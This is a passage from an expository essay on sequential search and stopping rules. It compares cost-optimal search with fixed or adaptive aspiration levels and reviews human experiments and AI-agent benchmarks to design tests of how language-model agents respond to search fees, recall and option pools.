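A threshold can fall during a search even if the agent isn't planning ahead, because each unsatisfactory supplier lowers an adaptive aspiration level. On a single list of five, each supplier the agent sees also leaves one fewer to see, so a falling threshold fits both explanations.

The experimenter can separate them by varying the length of the list while keeping the agent's history the same. For instance, the agent sees a 30, then a 45, then a planted 55. The experimenter tells the agent in some runs that the list has four suppliers, with one still to see, and in others that it has thirteen, with ten still to see. The adaptive agent in the next table again starts at 90 and drops by 2 after each miss, so its level at the third supplier is 86 whatever the length of the list.

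| Rule | No recall, 1 left | No recall, 10 left | Recall, 1 left | Recall, 10 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-optimal search | Accepts 55 | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| Aspiration level 80 | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| Aspiration level 50 | Accepts 55 | Accepts 55 | Accepts 55 | Accepts 55 |
| Adaptive aspiration | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| Accepts anything near the end | Accepts 55 | Goes on | Accepts 55 | Goes on |

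The behavior in the last row is a real possibility for AI agents. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), doubling a stated budget moved agents' answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, so an agent that responds to list length may only be timing its choice to the deadline. The two recall columns reveal this, because a cost-optimal agent with recall ignores list length. An agent that only tries to avoid losing options would accept the 55 more often without recall at both lengths. Only cost-optimal search predicts a change confined to the short list without recall.

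A planted value of 55 works well because a wrong choice loses about the same number of points in both short-list conditions. With one supplier left, continuing without recall loses 7 points on average, and stopping with recall loses about 8. The measure is how much list length changes the acceptance rate without recall, minus how much it changes the rate with recall. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of this measure is at most 10 percentage points, much smaller than the 100-percentage-point effect that a perfectly cost-optimal agent would show.

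An agent following a crude rule, such as accepting anything above average near the end of the list, would also pass this test. Using several planted values at several list lengths would make the test harder. For example, a cost-optimal agent without recall should accept a 65 with two suppliers left but reject it with five left, because its threshold is then 72.2.

In *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*, Marcu and Noussair (2022) had 177 students play sellers of a fictitious item. Some students saw up to four offers per search and others up to ten. Offers ranged from 0 to 1,000, and each offer after the first cost 10. With no recall, the recursion gives an optimal threshold for the first offer of 676 when the limit is four offers and 809 when it is ten. No offer has been rejected at that point in the search, so an acceptance level that drops after each rejection can't explain a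 difference between the two groups' first-offer thresholds.

The students' thresholds for the first offer were modestly below the optimal ones in every condition. Without recall, they looked at an average of 2.25 offers on the short list and 3.52 on the long one, compared with 2.23 and 3.91 for an optimal searcher. A fixed threshold that produced 2.25 looks on the short list would produce only about 2.6 on the long one, so the students' longer search is good evidence that people take the number of remaining offers into account.

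It doesn't entirely rule out adaptive aspiration levels, because each student kept the same list length through 180 searches. Students with ten offers per search would have found acceptable ones more easily, which could have raised those levels. An AI agent can start every run with an empty context, so aspiration levels learned in earlier runs can't carry over.

Half of the sessions allowed recall with probability one half at each stage. Marcu and Noussair say they didn't design the experiment to measure the effect of recall, because optimal behaviour is so similar under partial recall and no recall. An experiment on agents should therefore compare full recall with no recall, for which the thresholds are 80 and 48 when one supplier is left.

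### Paying to keep an option

Marcu and Noussair ran their experiment mainly to study price freezes, such as those airlines sell to customers who want more time to decide. In two of the three blocks of searches, a student could pay a fee of 10 or 40 to keep one offer available until the end of the search.

The same idea would be a useful addition to the supplier task. An agent with a fixed standard has no reason to pay for a hold, because it accepts any supplier that meets the standard and doesn't want the rest. A cost-optimal agent without recall would pay to hold some suppliers that it wouldn't accept immediately. With one supplier left and a holding fee of 2 points, it should turn down anything below 20, hold anything from 20 to about 72, and accept anything higher. For example, a supplier scoring 50 is worth 50 if the agent accepts it and 58.5 on average if the agent pays for a hold and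 looks at the last supplier.

The range of offers worth holding shrinks when more options remain, and Marcu and Noussair prove that it disappears at the start of a sufficiently long list. This happens even though a hold lasts longer on a long list, because a searcher with many offers to come is likely to find something better than the one it would have held.

The students followed this pattern but bought too few holds. With no recall and a fee of 10, they bought a hold in 38% of searches on the short list and 26% on the long one, whereas an optimal searcher would have done so in 72% and 38%. If an agent bought holds mainly near the end of a list, a fixed standard would be hard-pressed to explain it. Occasional holds at random points would be much weaker evidence against a fixed standard, because a model may use a tool simply because it is available.

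### Going back before the list ends

When the agent has recall, an early return to an option it passed over counts against any fixed threshold, whether or not the agent calculated it. Suppose an agent passes over a 70, looks at two worse suppliers and then goes back to the 70 with several suppliers still unseen. An agent with a fixed threshold would have either taken the 70 at once or kept looking. A return at the end of the list is consistent with a fixed threshold, because an agent that has found nothing above its threshold may as well take the best option it has seen.

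Several other rules do produce early returns:

- Under fixed-sample search, the agent might plan three looks and find the best supplier on the first.
- An adaptive agent that starts at 90 and drops by 2 will pass over an 87, see a 40, and then find that the 87 meets its new level of 86.
- An agent that is learning the distribution may expect less after some poor draws and settle for an earlier option.
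- Rising fees can make an earlier option good enough, because each further look becomes less worthwhile.

Early returns can also be optimal when the options look different in advance. An agent whose best option so far is worth 65 should open a box with an index of 90. If that box contains only 30 and the next-best box has an index of 60, the agent should go back to the 65. The supplier task avoids the last three explanations by stating the distribution, keeping the fee constant and making all the suppliers look alike.

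In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing Behavior*, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2012) looked for early returns among people buying books online. They used ComScore's records of what a large panel of internet users browsed and bought in 2002 and 2004. They sorted the bookstores into four groups, including Amazon and Barnes & Noble, and treated each group as one store. They assumed that buyers knew about any store they had visited before.

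In the week before a purchase, 76% of buyers visited only one store, so they provide no evidence either way. Of those who visited more than one, 35% went back to an earlier store to buy, and 45% of those who went back had not yet visited every store they knew. These early returns therefore account for about 16% of purchases by buyers who visited more than one store, and less than 4% of all purchases.

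A second test used prices. A high price makes a buyer with a threshold more likely to continue searching, but doesn't affect whether a buyer with a fixed sample continues. Among buyers who visited only one of Amazon and Barnes & Noble, 64% had started at the store with the lower or equal price, compared with 62% of those who visited both. De los Santos and colleagues conclude that fixed-sample search describes book buyers better than a threshold does.

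This result counts against first-acceptable stopping as much as against cost-optimal search. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, another set of lecture slides, notes that a satisficer should also buy from the last store visited unless it has visited them all. He warns that the data have little statistical power. The researchers saw only the price each buyer paid and filled in the others from recent purchases, on average 11 days away. Buyers also had favourite stores, and about 36% did not choose the cheapest store they had visited. Someone who checks Barnes & Noble and then returns to Amazon may do so for its faster delivery, without having planned in advance to check two stores.

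Learning about prices could explain some of the returns, but only if search costs fall within a narrow range. In an earlier working paper, *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing Behavior*, De los Santos and colleagues describe a buyer who knows of five stores and expects prices between $6 and $12. The buyer finds a book for $7 at Amazon, checks Barnes & Noble and returns to Amazon. Learning explains this only if each visit costs the buyer between 7 and 8 cents, while a plan to sample two stores explains it at any cost from 50 cents to $1.

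### What an agent may take and what it can see

No published study appears to have given an AI agent the same list with and without recall. The closest task is in *LatentGym* (2026), which shows a language model 20 values one at a time and makes it accept or skip each before seeing the next. The model must take the last value if it skips all the others. The task never allows recall and has no search cost. The model earns full credit only for choosing the highest value and partial credit otherwise, so the thresholds in this section don't apply. By contrast, systems that sample repeatedly from a language model usually allow recall. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization*, for example, the payoff is the best reward so far minus the total cost of sampling.

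An experiment on agents has to separate the ability to return to an earlier option from memory of that option, since "recall" can suggest either. Di Cagno and colleagues point out that economists use "no recall" to mean that an earlier offer is gone, even though the searcher may remember it well. A language model, by contrast, relies on its context window, the text it can process at one time, for information from earlier in a task. A supplier can be unavailable while its value is still in the context window, or available after its value has dropped out. The second case can arise by accident when software shortens a long transcript to make room.

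Experimenters can separately control whether an earlier option is still available and whether the model can still see it. They can set availability through the tool that accepts a supplier, and visibility by editing the transcript the model receives. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), for instance, each prompt included the history of a fishing game. The paper's example history lists the catch the model chose in the previous round but leaves out the two it passed over.

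| | Earlier values stay in the context | Earlier values removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent may go back** | Ordinary recall | Permission to return, but no record of what is there |
| **Agent may not go back** | Ordinary search without recall | No way back and no record of earlier failures |

In the top right condition, an agent that is allowed to return to an earlier 55 but can no longer see it may treat the option as lost. Its threshold could then fall near the end of the list as if returning were forbidden, and an experimenter could mistake this forgetting for planning. To check for this, the experimenter can keep one line in the context giving the best available supplier and its value. A cost-optimal agent needs no other part of the history, so with that line its threshold should go back up to 80.

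In the bottom left condition, the agent may compare new suppliers with ones it can no longer have. It might turn down a 60 because it remembers an 85, even though an unavailable supplier doesn't affect the value of looking again. The agent may also misunderstand the rule, so the instructions and each tool result should say that earlier suppliers are gone, and the log should record any attempt to accept one. Researchers should analyze runs with such attempts separately, because the agent may have passed over good suppliers believing it could return to them.

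The bottom right condition allows a control that isn't possible with people, because they can't forget earlier options on request. The experimenter removes every earlier supplier from the transcript and gives the model only the current value, the fee, the distribution and the number of suppliers left. With no record of its failures, the model can't lower its aspiration level in response to them. If it still accepts a 55 with one supplier left and refuses it with ten left, adaptation during the search can't be the reason. The agent must not have a notes file or any other memory that survives the edit, and the prompt shouldn't mention how many suppliers the agent has already seen.

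## Changing the cost of each further look

The most direct way to tell the two rules apart is to change the fee for each look and keep everything else the same. A cost-optimal agent has to change its threshold when the fee changes, but an agent with a fixed aspiration level has no reason to.

### Predictions at three fees

In the base example, the reservation value is 100 − √(200c). The next table compares a cost-optimal agent with one that has an aspiration level of 80.

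| Fee per look | Cost-optimal: threshold | Average looks | Average payoff | Aspiration level 80: threshold | Average looks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 80 | 5 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 80 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 60 | 80 | 5 | 50 |

At a fee of 8, the agent with the fixed level still looks at five suppliers on average, so it spends 40 points to get a supplier worth 90.

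The reservation value falls with the square root of the fee, so small changes in the fee have little effect on it. Raising the fee from 2 to 3 lowers the reservation value only from 80 to about 75.5, so fees that differ by a factor of four make a much better test. The list also needs to be longer at low fees. At a fee of 0.5, a list of fifty suppliers would contain nothing above 90 about once in 200 runs. With a hundred suppliers, this would happen less than once in 30,000 runs.

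A private cost on top of the fee lowers an agent's thresholds but doesn't make them equal. If the agent adds a private cost of 3 points to every look, its thresholds should be about 74, 68 and 53, and the costs implied by those thresholds should still differ by exactly as much as the fees do.

An adaptive aspiration level doesn't respond to the fee either if the agent starts every run with an empty context. If the agent does many searches in a row and sees its scores after fees, it could treat the low scores caused by high fees as failure and lower its aspiration level.

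Alternatively, the agent may apply a fixed standard to its score after fees. If it requires a final score of 70 and the fee is 8 per look, it needs a 78 on the first look, an 86 on the second and a 94 on the third. Its threshold therefore rises with the fee, whereas cost-optimal search predicts that it falls.

### Why the number of looks isn't enough

An agent can look less often at higher fees without having a threshold, so counting looks is not enough to identify one, even though the count comes straight from the log. A fixed-sample searcher that chooses its sample size to suit the fee would plan on 13, 6 and 3 suppliers at the three fees, which is close to the 10, 5 and 2.5 of a cost-optimal agent. An agent that refuses to spend more than 10 points would look at 20, 5 and 1.

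Planted options separate these rules. The experimenter can put a poor supplier first and either a 70 or an 85 second.

| Fee | Cost-optimal, offered 70 | Cost-optimal, offered 85 | Aspiration level 80, offered 70 | Aspiration level 80, offered 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on | Accepts |
| 2 | Goes on | Accepts | Goes on | Accepts |
| 8 | Accepts | Accepts | Goes on | Accepts |

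The fixed-sample searcher would go on in all six conditions, because even its smallest sample has three suppliers.

An experiment on people shows that the number of looks can be misleading. Di Cagno and colleagues varied the fee between 10 and 100 points and fitted a Poisson regression to the number of offers people requested. The coefficient on the fee was −0.0052, with a standard error of 0.0010. Each extra point on the fee cut the expected number of offers by about 0.5%, or about 37% between a fee of 10 and a fee of 100.

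The distribution of offers changed along with the fee, which weakens this result as evidence for cost-optimal search. In four of the five rounds, the two changes almost cancelled out and left the optimal threshold near 600. The next table shows the average number of offers that two kinds of searcher would request in each round, along with the actual average for the 28 people whose fee was fixed within a round.

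| Round | Fee | Optimal threshold | Offers, optimal searcher | Offers, aspiration level 600 | Offers, actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 599.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 598.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 761.1 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 600.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 596.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

A person with a fixed level of 600 would average 2.6 offers at a fee of 100 and 4.2 at fees of 10 and 20, so a fixed level also produces a negative coefficient. Only round 3 separates the two rules. People searched much longer in that round than a fixed level of 600 predicts, which favours cost-optimal search, but three of the 28 people account for nearly half of the offers.

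### When the agent doesn't know what it could gain

An agent that isn't satisficing can still fail to respond to the fee if it has no idea what another look might turn up, because it then can't weigh the look against its cost. *Calibrate-Then-Act* tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks.

One experiment used the single-prize version of Pandora's box, in which each check discounts the final reward. It consisted of 100 games with three boxes. The discount factor varied between 0 and 1, and the odds for each box also varied. In some conditions the model was told the odds, and in some it wrote out its reasoning before acting.

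| Condition | Games that matched the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Odds not stated, thinking off | 11% | 0.441 |
| Odds not stated, thinking on | 23% | 0.476 |
| Odds stated, thinking off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Odds stated, thinking on | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The optimal policy starts with the most likely box. A model that doesn't know the odds can pick that box only by chance, about one time in three, so the 23% is weaker evidence against the model than it seems.

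In one game, the model responded correctly to the discount but used the wrong odds. The true odds for the three boxes were 4%, 68% and 28%, and the discount factor was 0.2, so each check cut the reward to a fifth of its value. Without the odds, the model assumed that each box had a one in three chance. It calculated that guessing immediately was worth 0.33 and checking first about 0.13, so it guessed, which was the right choice under that assumption. When given the odds, it guessed the 68% box.

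With thinking off, the model had the odds but checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then guessed the last one, when a correct guess was worth only 0.04. It therefore needed both the odds and thinking turned on to reason about them.

In the second task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions. It could answer from memory or retrieve a document first, but retrieval multiplied the reward by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Suppose the model would be right 60% of the time after retrieval and the discount factor is 0.5. The expected reward from retrieval is then 30% of the full reward, so the model should answer from memory only if its chance of being right is above 30%.

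With thinking off, the model retrieved a document for 97.7% of questions, and the discount had almost no effect. With thinking on, it retrieved for 61.4%, and the discount still had only a weak effect. The researchers observed that the model often answered if it had a plausible answer and retrieved otherwise, which is very close to first-acceptable stopping.

The researchers then gave the model an estimate of its chance of being right from memory. They produced this estimate by asking the model how confident it was and correcting the stated confidence using results from other questions. The overall retrieval rate barely changed, at 65.3%, but the model now retrieved much more often when the retrieval cost was low than when it was high. Average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. The model's earlier behaviour had looked like a fixed standard, but it came at least partly from lacking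 this estimate.

The third task involved reading data files whose format the model didn't know. The model could test one formatting detail at a time or try running code, and each action reduced the reward. Depending on the condition, a code attempt reduced the reward by half as much as a test, the same amount, twice as much or four times as much. Trying the most likely format straight away is often better when the penalty for running code is small, while testing first is better when it is large.

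The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning to maximize the discounted reward, and showed it every training task at all four relative costs. Its average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.259, but it never ran code before testing, at any relative cost. The filenames contained clues to the format. In one example, the trained model noted that a .tsv file usually uses tabs, then decided it should confirm this.

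A second version of the model was trained with estimated odds for each format. Unlike the first version, it varied its first action with the cost, and it earned 0.268. It beat the first version significantly only when a code attempt cost no more than a test. If the researchers had tried only code attempts that cost more than a test, the first version's fixed habit of testing first would have looked like a good response to the cost.

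The file-reading results suggest that stated odds help because of their values, not simply because they prompt a model to calculate. Replacing the estimates with equal odds for every option cut the reward to 0.251, slightly below that of the model trained without estimates. But all these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might form better estimates on its own.

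The supplier task avoids most of this problem because its instructions include the distribution of values. In a task without that information, a threshold that stays the same when the fee changes is weak evidence of a fixed standard.

### Cost sensitivity in larger models

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use a price list. Each task is a series of travel-planning steps. A model can pay for the steps separately or buy bundles that cover several steps, and each bundle's price varies randomly around the sum of its parts. The study tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

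On tasks with five steps, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 59.8%. GPT-4o found it in 13.7%, barely better than the 10.8% for a simple greedy rule. GPT-5's success rate fell below 75% on tasks with eight steps. When prices changed partway through without notice, its rate fell to 34.9% in the hardest setting.

Every task required all the steps, so none of these models had to decide when to stop. But the results show that the strongest models of 2025 could read prices and act on them. They also suggest two precautions for the supplier task. The fees should be widely spaced, partly because Liu and colleagues found that models did better when prices differed more. The fee should also stay constant within a run, because an agent that doesn't respond to a silent change may not have noticed it.

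Other results look like insensitivity to cost but don't test for it. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool and 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and its deep-research version, Kimi-K2, two versions of Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Hermes3-3B.

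As the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while the cost per correct answer kept rising. They calculated this cost afterwards, counting each search as 500 generated tokens. But the model wasn't trying to maximise a payoff that included this cost, so it had no stated reason to economise. The results for unanswerable questions are better evidence that it stopped badly. o4-mini correctly declined to answer less often as its search limit rose, which is a loss even if searching is free.

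The most recent evidence on frontier models comes from *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026). A model decides whether to launch a system, such as a fraud detector, and can inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure loses 150 and a cancellation earns nothing. In one experiment with 50 scenarios, all four models inspected the evidence every time when no points were deducted for it. Inspection fell sharply when it deducted 60 points.

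| Model | Inspected when free | Inspected at a cost of 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% |

Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had inspected less in them before, so the typical drop may be smaller, but the models clearly responded to the cost.

The models were much less sensitive to the probability of a problem. Suppose that every problem would cause a failure and that the model cancels whenever it finds one. An inspection then saves an average of 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. If an inspection costs 30 points, a cost-optimal model would skip it at 10% and inspect at 70%. In the full benchmark, raising the probability from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Changing the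 severity of the problem had a far larger effect, moving o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%.

So a model can respond strongly to cost without weighing it properly against the expected gain. This task also offers only one optional look, so it doesn't show how these models would behave in a longer search. An experiment with the supplier task should check both whether the threshold moves and how far.

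### What makes a cost real to an agent

The simplest way to impose a cost is to state it in the prompt, but this may have little effect if nothing visible happens when the agent incurs it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still answered at the deadline when each call had a stated price of 0.05 against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The price can also go in the tool's description. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) includes two such descriptions for a web search tool, only one of which gives the number of calls remaining. The supplier task should leave that number out because it would give the agent a deadline as well as a cost.

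A second option is to deduct the fee from a running score that the agent sees after each call. This keeps the fee in view, but the agent may start reacting to what it has already spent. A cost-optimal agent ignores past fees because it can't get them back. To test whether past fees affect the agent, the experimenter can charge 8 points for each of the first two looks in some runs and 0.5 in others, then 2 points for each later look in all runs. If the first two suppliers are poor, a cost-optimal agent should have a threshold of 80 at the third either way. An agent with a spending limit will stop sooner after the expensive start.

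A visible score matters only if the agent is trying to maximise it. An agent told just to find a good supplier could reasonably treat the fees as unimportant, so the instructions have to define success as the supplier's value minus all fees.

A third option is to build the cost into training by shrinking the agent's reward with every action, as the file-reading experiment did. But the agent may learn a single habit that works well on average, so the experimenter should test it at costs that weren't used in training.

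Discounts also imply different thresholds from fees, because a discount takes more from a good option than from a poor one. An agent holding a supplier worth y is indifferent about another look when

y = γ(50 + y²/200)

where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.95 gives a threshold of about 72, and a discount factor of 0.8 gives 50.

Making a tool slower usually doesn't add a search cost for a language model, because the software waits for the tool to finish and then passes the model the same text whether the tool took a second or an hour. Delay becomes a search cost if the transcript shows how much time has passed and the payoff depends on it. Long or complicated supplier descriptions add a search cost even when the fee is zero, because they take up space in the context window.

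The wording can also change how models interpret a cost. In one of Tafveez's conditions, asking for the evidence would trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspected almost every time, even though this put the whole payoff at risk. Tafveez suggests that such language may make an inspection look like part of the procedure. A plain fee in points is less likely to have this effect.

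### Checking that the agent understood the fee

If an agent's threshold stays at 80 at every fee, the experimenter needs to know whether the agent took the fee into account. One can check this by offering two tools that reveal the same next supplier, one for 2 points and the other for 3. An agent with a fixed aspiration level can still prefer to save a point. If an agent often picks the 3-point tool, it probably hasn't registered the fee, and its threshold is weak evidence about its stopping rule.

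The experimenter can also ask the agent some questions:

- You have looked at four suppliers at 2 points each and you accept one worth 75. What is your score? (67)
- Your best supplier so far is worth 70. What is the chance that the next one is better, and by how much on average when it is? (30%, by 15 points)
- Is one more look worth a fee of 2 points? Is it worth a fee of 8? (Yes, then no, because the expected gain is 4.5)

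The first question tests whether the agent understands the payoff, the second whether it has the right beliefs about the pool, and the third whether it can combine them. The questions could prompt a calculation that the agent wouldn't otherwise make, so the experimenter should ask them in a separate copy of the conversation, then discard that copy.

| Result at fees of 0.5, 2 and 8 | Most likely explanation |
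|---|---|
| Same threshold, cheaper tool, all answers correct | A fixed standard, which counts against cost-optimal search |
| Same threshold, often the more expensive tool or a wrong score | The agent ignored or misunderstood the fee |
| Same threshold, wrong answer about the next supplier | The agent has the wrong beliefs about the pool |
| Same threshold, only the last answer wrong | The agent can't do the calculation that cost-optimal search requires |
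| Threshold falls by less than predicted | Some weighing of cost, perhaps with a private cost per call |
| Threshold rises with the fee | A fixed standard for the score after fees |
| Fewer looks at higher fees, but no threshold | A sample size or spending limit |

An agent's explanation of why it stopped is a poor substitute for these checks. In Tafveez's experiments, the models often cited the probability of a problem as a reason for their decisions, but changing that probability usually made little difference to what they did.

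## Shifting the quality and number of options

A reservation value depends on both the fee and how much the next supplier is likely to be worth, so the experimenter can keep the fee at 2 points and change the pool of suppliers. A cost-optimal agent should adjust its threshold to the new pool, while an agent with a fixed aspiration level should keep its old one. The experimenter can also lengthen the list as a comparison, since with recall this shouldn't change either agent's threshold.

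### Four pools at the same fee

When every value between a and b is equally likely and a look costs c, the calculation from the base example gives

R = b − √(2c(b − a))

Adding 50 points to every supplier's score moves the range from 0–100 to 50–150 and raises the reservation value by exactly 50, from 80 to 130. Narrowing the range to 25–75 leaves the average score at 50 but lowers the reservation value to 60.9, because the pool no longer contains suppliers who score above 75. The reservation value depends more on the top of the distribution than on its average, and Wan and colleagues note that it is higher when the distribution has a heavier right tail.

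An agent with an aspiration level of 80 does badly in both new pools. When the range is 50–150, it accepts 70% of suppliers, stops after 1.4 looks on average and earns about 112 points, against 130 for the cost-optimal agent. When the range is 25–75, it never finds an acceptable supplier, so on a list of fifty it uses up 100 points in search fees and ends up with a supplier worth about 74.

The next table adds two rules that use the pool but ignore the fee. It also adds a fourth pool in which every value is five times as large.

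| Threshold under each rule | 0–100 | 50–150 | 25–75 | 0–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-optimal search | 80 | 130 | 60.9 | 455.3 |
| Aspiration level of 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 (never reached) | 80 |
| Top fifth of the range | 80 | 130 | 65 | 400 |
| 30 points above the average | 80 | 130 | 80 (never reached) | 280 |

The adaptive agent, whose acceptance level starts at 90 and drops by 2 after each miss, will eventually accept a supplier from the 25–75 pool, but only after seeing several. In the simulations of *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, adjusting the level from evidence reduced the expected loss when the original level was out of reach. A planted option is therefore best placed first on the list, before the agent has seen any of the pool.

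If the first supplier is worth 70, a cost-optimal agent keeps searching when the range is 0–100 and accepts when it is 25–75. If the first supplier is worth 85, the agent accepts when the range is 0–100 and keeps searching when it is 50–150. In each comparison, an agent with a fixed level of 80 makes the same choice for both ranges, and so does the adaptive agent that starts at 90.

An agent that accepts anything in the top fifth of the range would pass both of these tests without considering the fee. To catch it, the experimenter can use the 0–500 pool and plant an option worth 430. The top-fifth agent accepts it, but the cost-optimal agent keeps searching because another look has an expected gain of 4.9 points and a fee of only 2. If the experimenter also raises the fee to 10 points, the reservation value falls to 400, and both agents should accept the 430.

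### People and the scale of prices

People seem to fail this last test. In *Search Costs and Context Effects*, Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to find a low price for an imaginary product in up to 100 shops. To see a shop's price, a worker had to type a 16-digit code, which took about a minute and a half. Workers knew the range of prices and kept the difference between the highest possible price and the price they paid. The researchers multiplied all the prices a worker saw by the same number, either 1, 3, 5 or 7.

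The researchers estimated the cost of a look at 16 cents, based on the workers' usual hourly earnings. The fourth column below gives the average optimal number of looks at that cost. The results cover the 528 workers who visited at least one shop.

| Price range | Average looks | Median looks | Optimal looks at 16 cents | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2–4 | 2.9 | 1 | 2.5 | $0.42 |
| $6–12 | 3.3 | 1 | 4.3 | $1.53 |
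| $10–20 | 2.6 | 1 | 5.6 | $2.86 |
| $14–28 | 3.5 | 1 | 6.6 | $3.79 |

Typing a code took the same work in every group, but the implied cost rose ninefold. Estimates from real markets show a similar pattern. Karle and colleagues list estimates of $1.35 per search for books, $8.70 for memory chips and more than $47 for electricity contracts. In those markets, expensive products may also be more complicated, or their buyers may have less time. The experiment rules out these explanations because it assigned workers to price ranges at random.

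A fixed acceptance threshold in dollars can't explain the result either, since any price a worker could find in the $2–4 range would be below every price in the $14–28 range. A relative standard, such as accepting a price in the bottom third of the range, would explain it. Karle and colleagues prefer the explanation that people weigh the cost of a look but judge savings in proportion to the prices involved. When they add this to their model, the implied cost is between 14 and 21 cents at every price scale, close to the 16 cents they measured.

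These two explanations differ in what should happen when the cost of a look changes but the prices don't. Düll, Karle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, used the same task and paid some workers 4, 8 or 12 cents for each shop they visited, which offsets part of the cost. The workers visited an average of 16.7, 23.3 and 19.0 shops respectively, with a median of two at every rate. The number of visits varied too much between workers for these averages to show which explanation is right. A few workers visited a great many shops, possibly because each visit earned them money.

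An AI agent may have learned the human habit of judging gains as proportions rather than absolute amounts. If the search cost implied by its choices rises with the scale of the values, the experimenter should keep the scale fixed and test whether the agent responds to changes in the fee before concluding that it ignores costs.

### Longer lists

With recall, lengthening the list makes the agent less likely to run out of suppliers but doesn't change its reservation value, which stays at 80 in the base example. The agent looks at an average of 4.5 suppliers on a list of ten, 4.9 on a list of twenty and 5.0 on a list of forty. An agent with a fixed aspiration level of 80 has the same averages.

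Caplin and colleagues tested this on students at New York University, in the experiment that paid people to reveal their provisional choices. Each option was a sum of money written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, such as "four plus eight minus three". Simple options had three operations and complex ones had seven. A list had 10, 20 or 40 options, all visible at once, so checking an option took only the effort of working out its sum. The values averaged about $4 and could go up to $35, and the instructions included a graph of their distribution.

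The students could change their selection whenever they liked during a round of up to 120 seconds. The computer paid them the value of whatever they had selected at a randomly chosen moment, so it was always in their interest to select the best option they had found so far. The researchers collected 1,066 rounds from 76 students. For 68 of the students, selections moved from lower to higher values far more consistently than random switching would produce, as expected if people examine options one at a time and keep the best.

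To estimate a threshold, the researchers checked whether, after each selection, the student went on to select something else. They counted a student as having stopped only if a better option remained on the list, because someone who already has the best option may have searched all the others. The estimated threshold is the value at which students were as likely to stop as to continue.

| Options on the list | Threshold, simple sums | Threshold, complex sums | Average value of the best option |
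|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 | $11.7 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 | $14.4 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 | $17.1 |

The last column follows from the distribution of values. The thresholds describe about 86% of decisions for simple sums and 78% for complex ones, compared with the 50% they would describe if someone stopped at random. Each threshold is a group average, and the method assumes that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same threshold, apart from random error.

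The thresholds were lower for complex sums at every list length. Cost-optimal search predicts this when each look takes more effort, but a fixed aspiration level doesn't. The thresholds also rose with list length, which neither rule predicts.

The rise in thresholds with list length is too large to dismiss. Caplin and colleagues also ran an ordinary version of the task, in which only the final choice counted and there was no time limit. In that version, the threshold for simple sums rose from $10.05 to $11.73 to $16.38 as the lists got longer. For these thresholds to be optimal, working out a simple sum would have to cost a student about 32 cents on a list of ten and 6 cents on a list of forty.

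The researchers suggest that people may search too much on long lists, possibly because they expect to feel more regret if they miss something. Or they may be using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where they don't know the distribution and a large selection gives them more reason to find out what is available. The students may also have been aiming to get close to the best option on the list, since their thresholds for simple sums were between 78% and 91% of its average value (last column of the table). They would then need a higher threshold on a longer list, because its best option is usually better.

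The payment method provided a further test, because searching became less likely to affect the payment as a round went on and the chance grew that the computer had already picked its moment. A cost-optimal searcher should lower its threshold as this happens. The researchers compared a fixed threshold with a falling one by checking pairs of decisions that should reveal a preference under each model. The decisions contradicted the fixed threshold in 24% of cases and the falling one in 32%, so the researchers found no evidence of a decline. There was weaker evidence that students took the payment method into account from the start, since their thresholds were lower than in the ordinary version for four of the six kinds of list.

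A fixed time limit fitted the results badly, because students who found a high value with their first selection stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer.

This experiment shows that the conclusion can depend heavily on which variable researchers change. If they had varied only the complexity of the sums, the students would have looked like cost-optimal searchers. But the results for list length and for time within a round fit better with a rule of thumb that people adjust to the setting, sometimes in the wrong direction.

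### Learning what the pool contains

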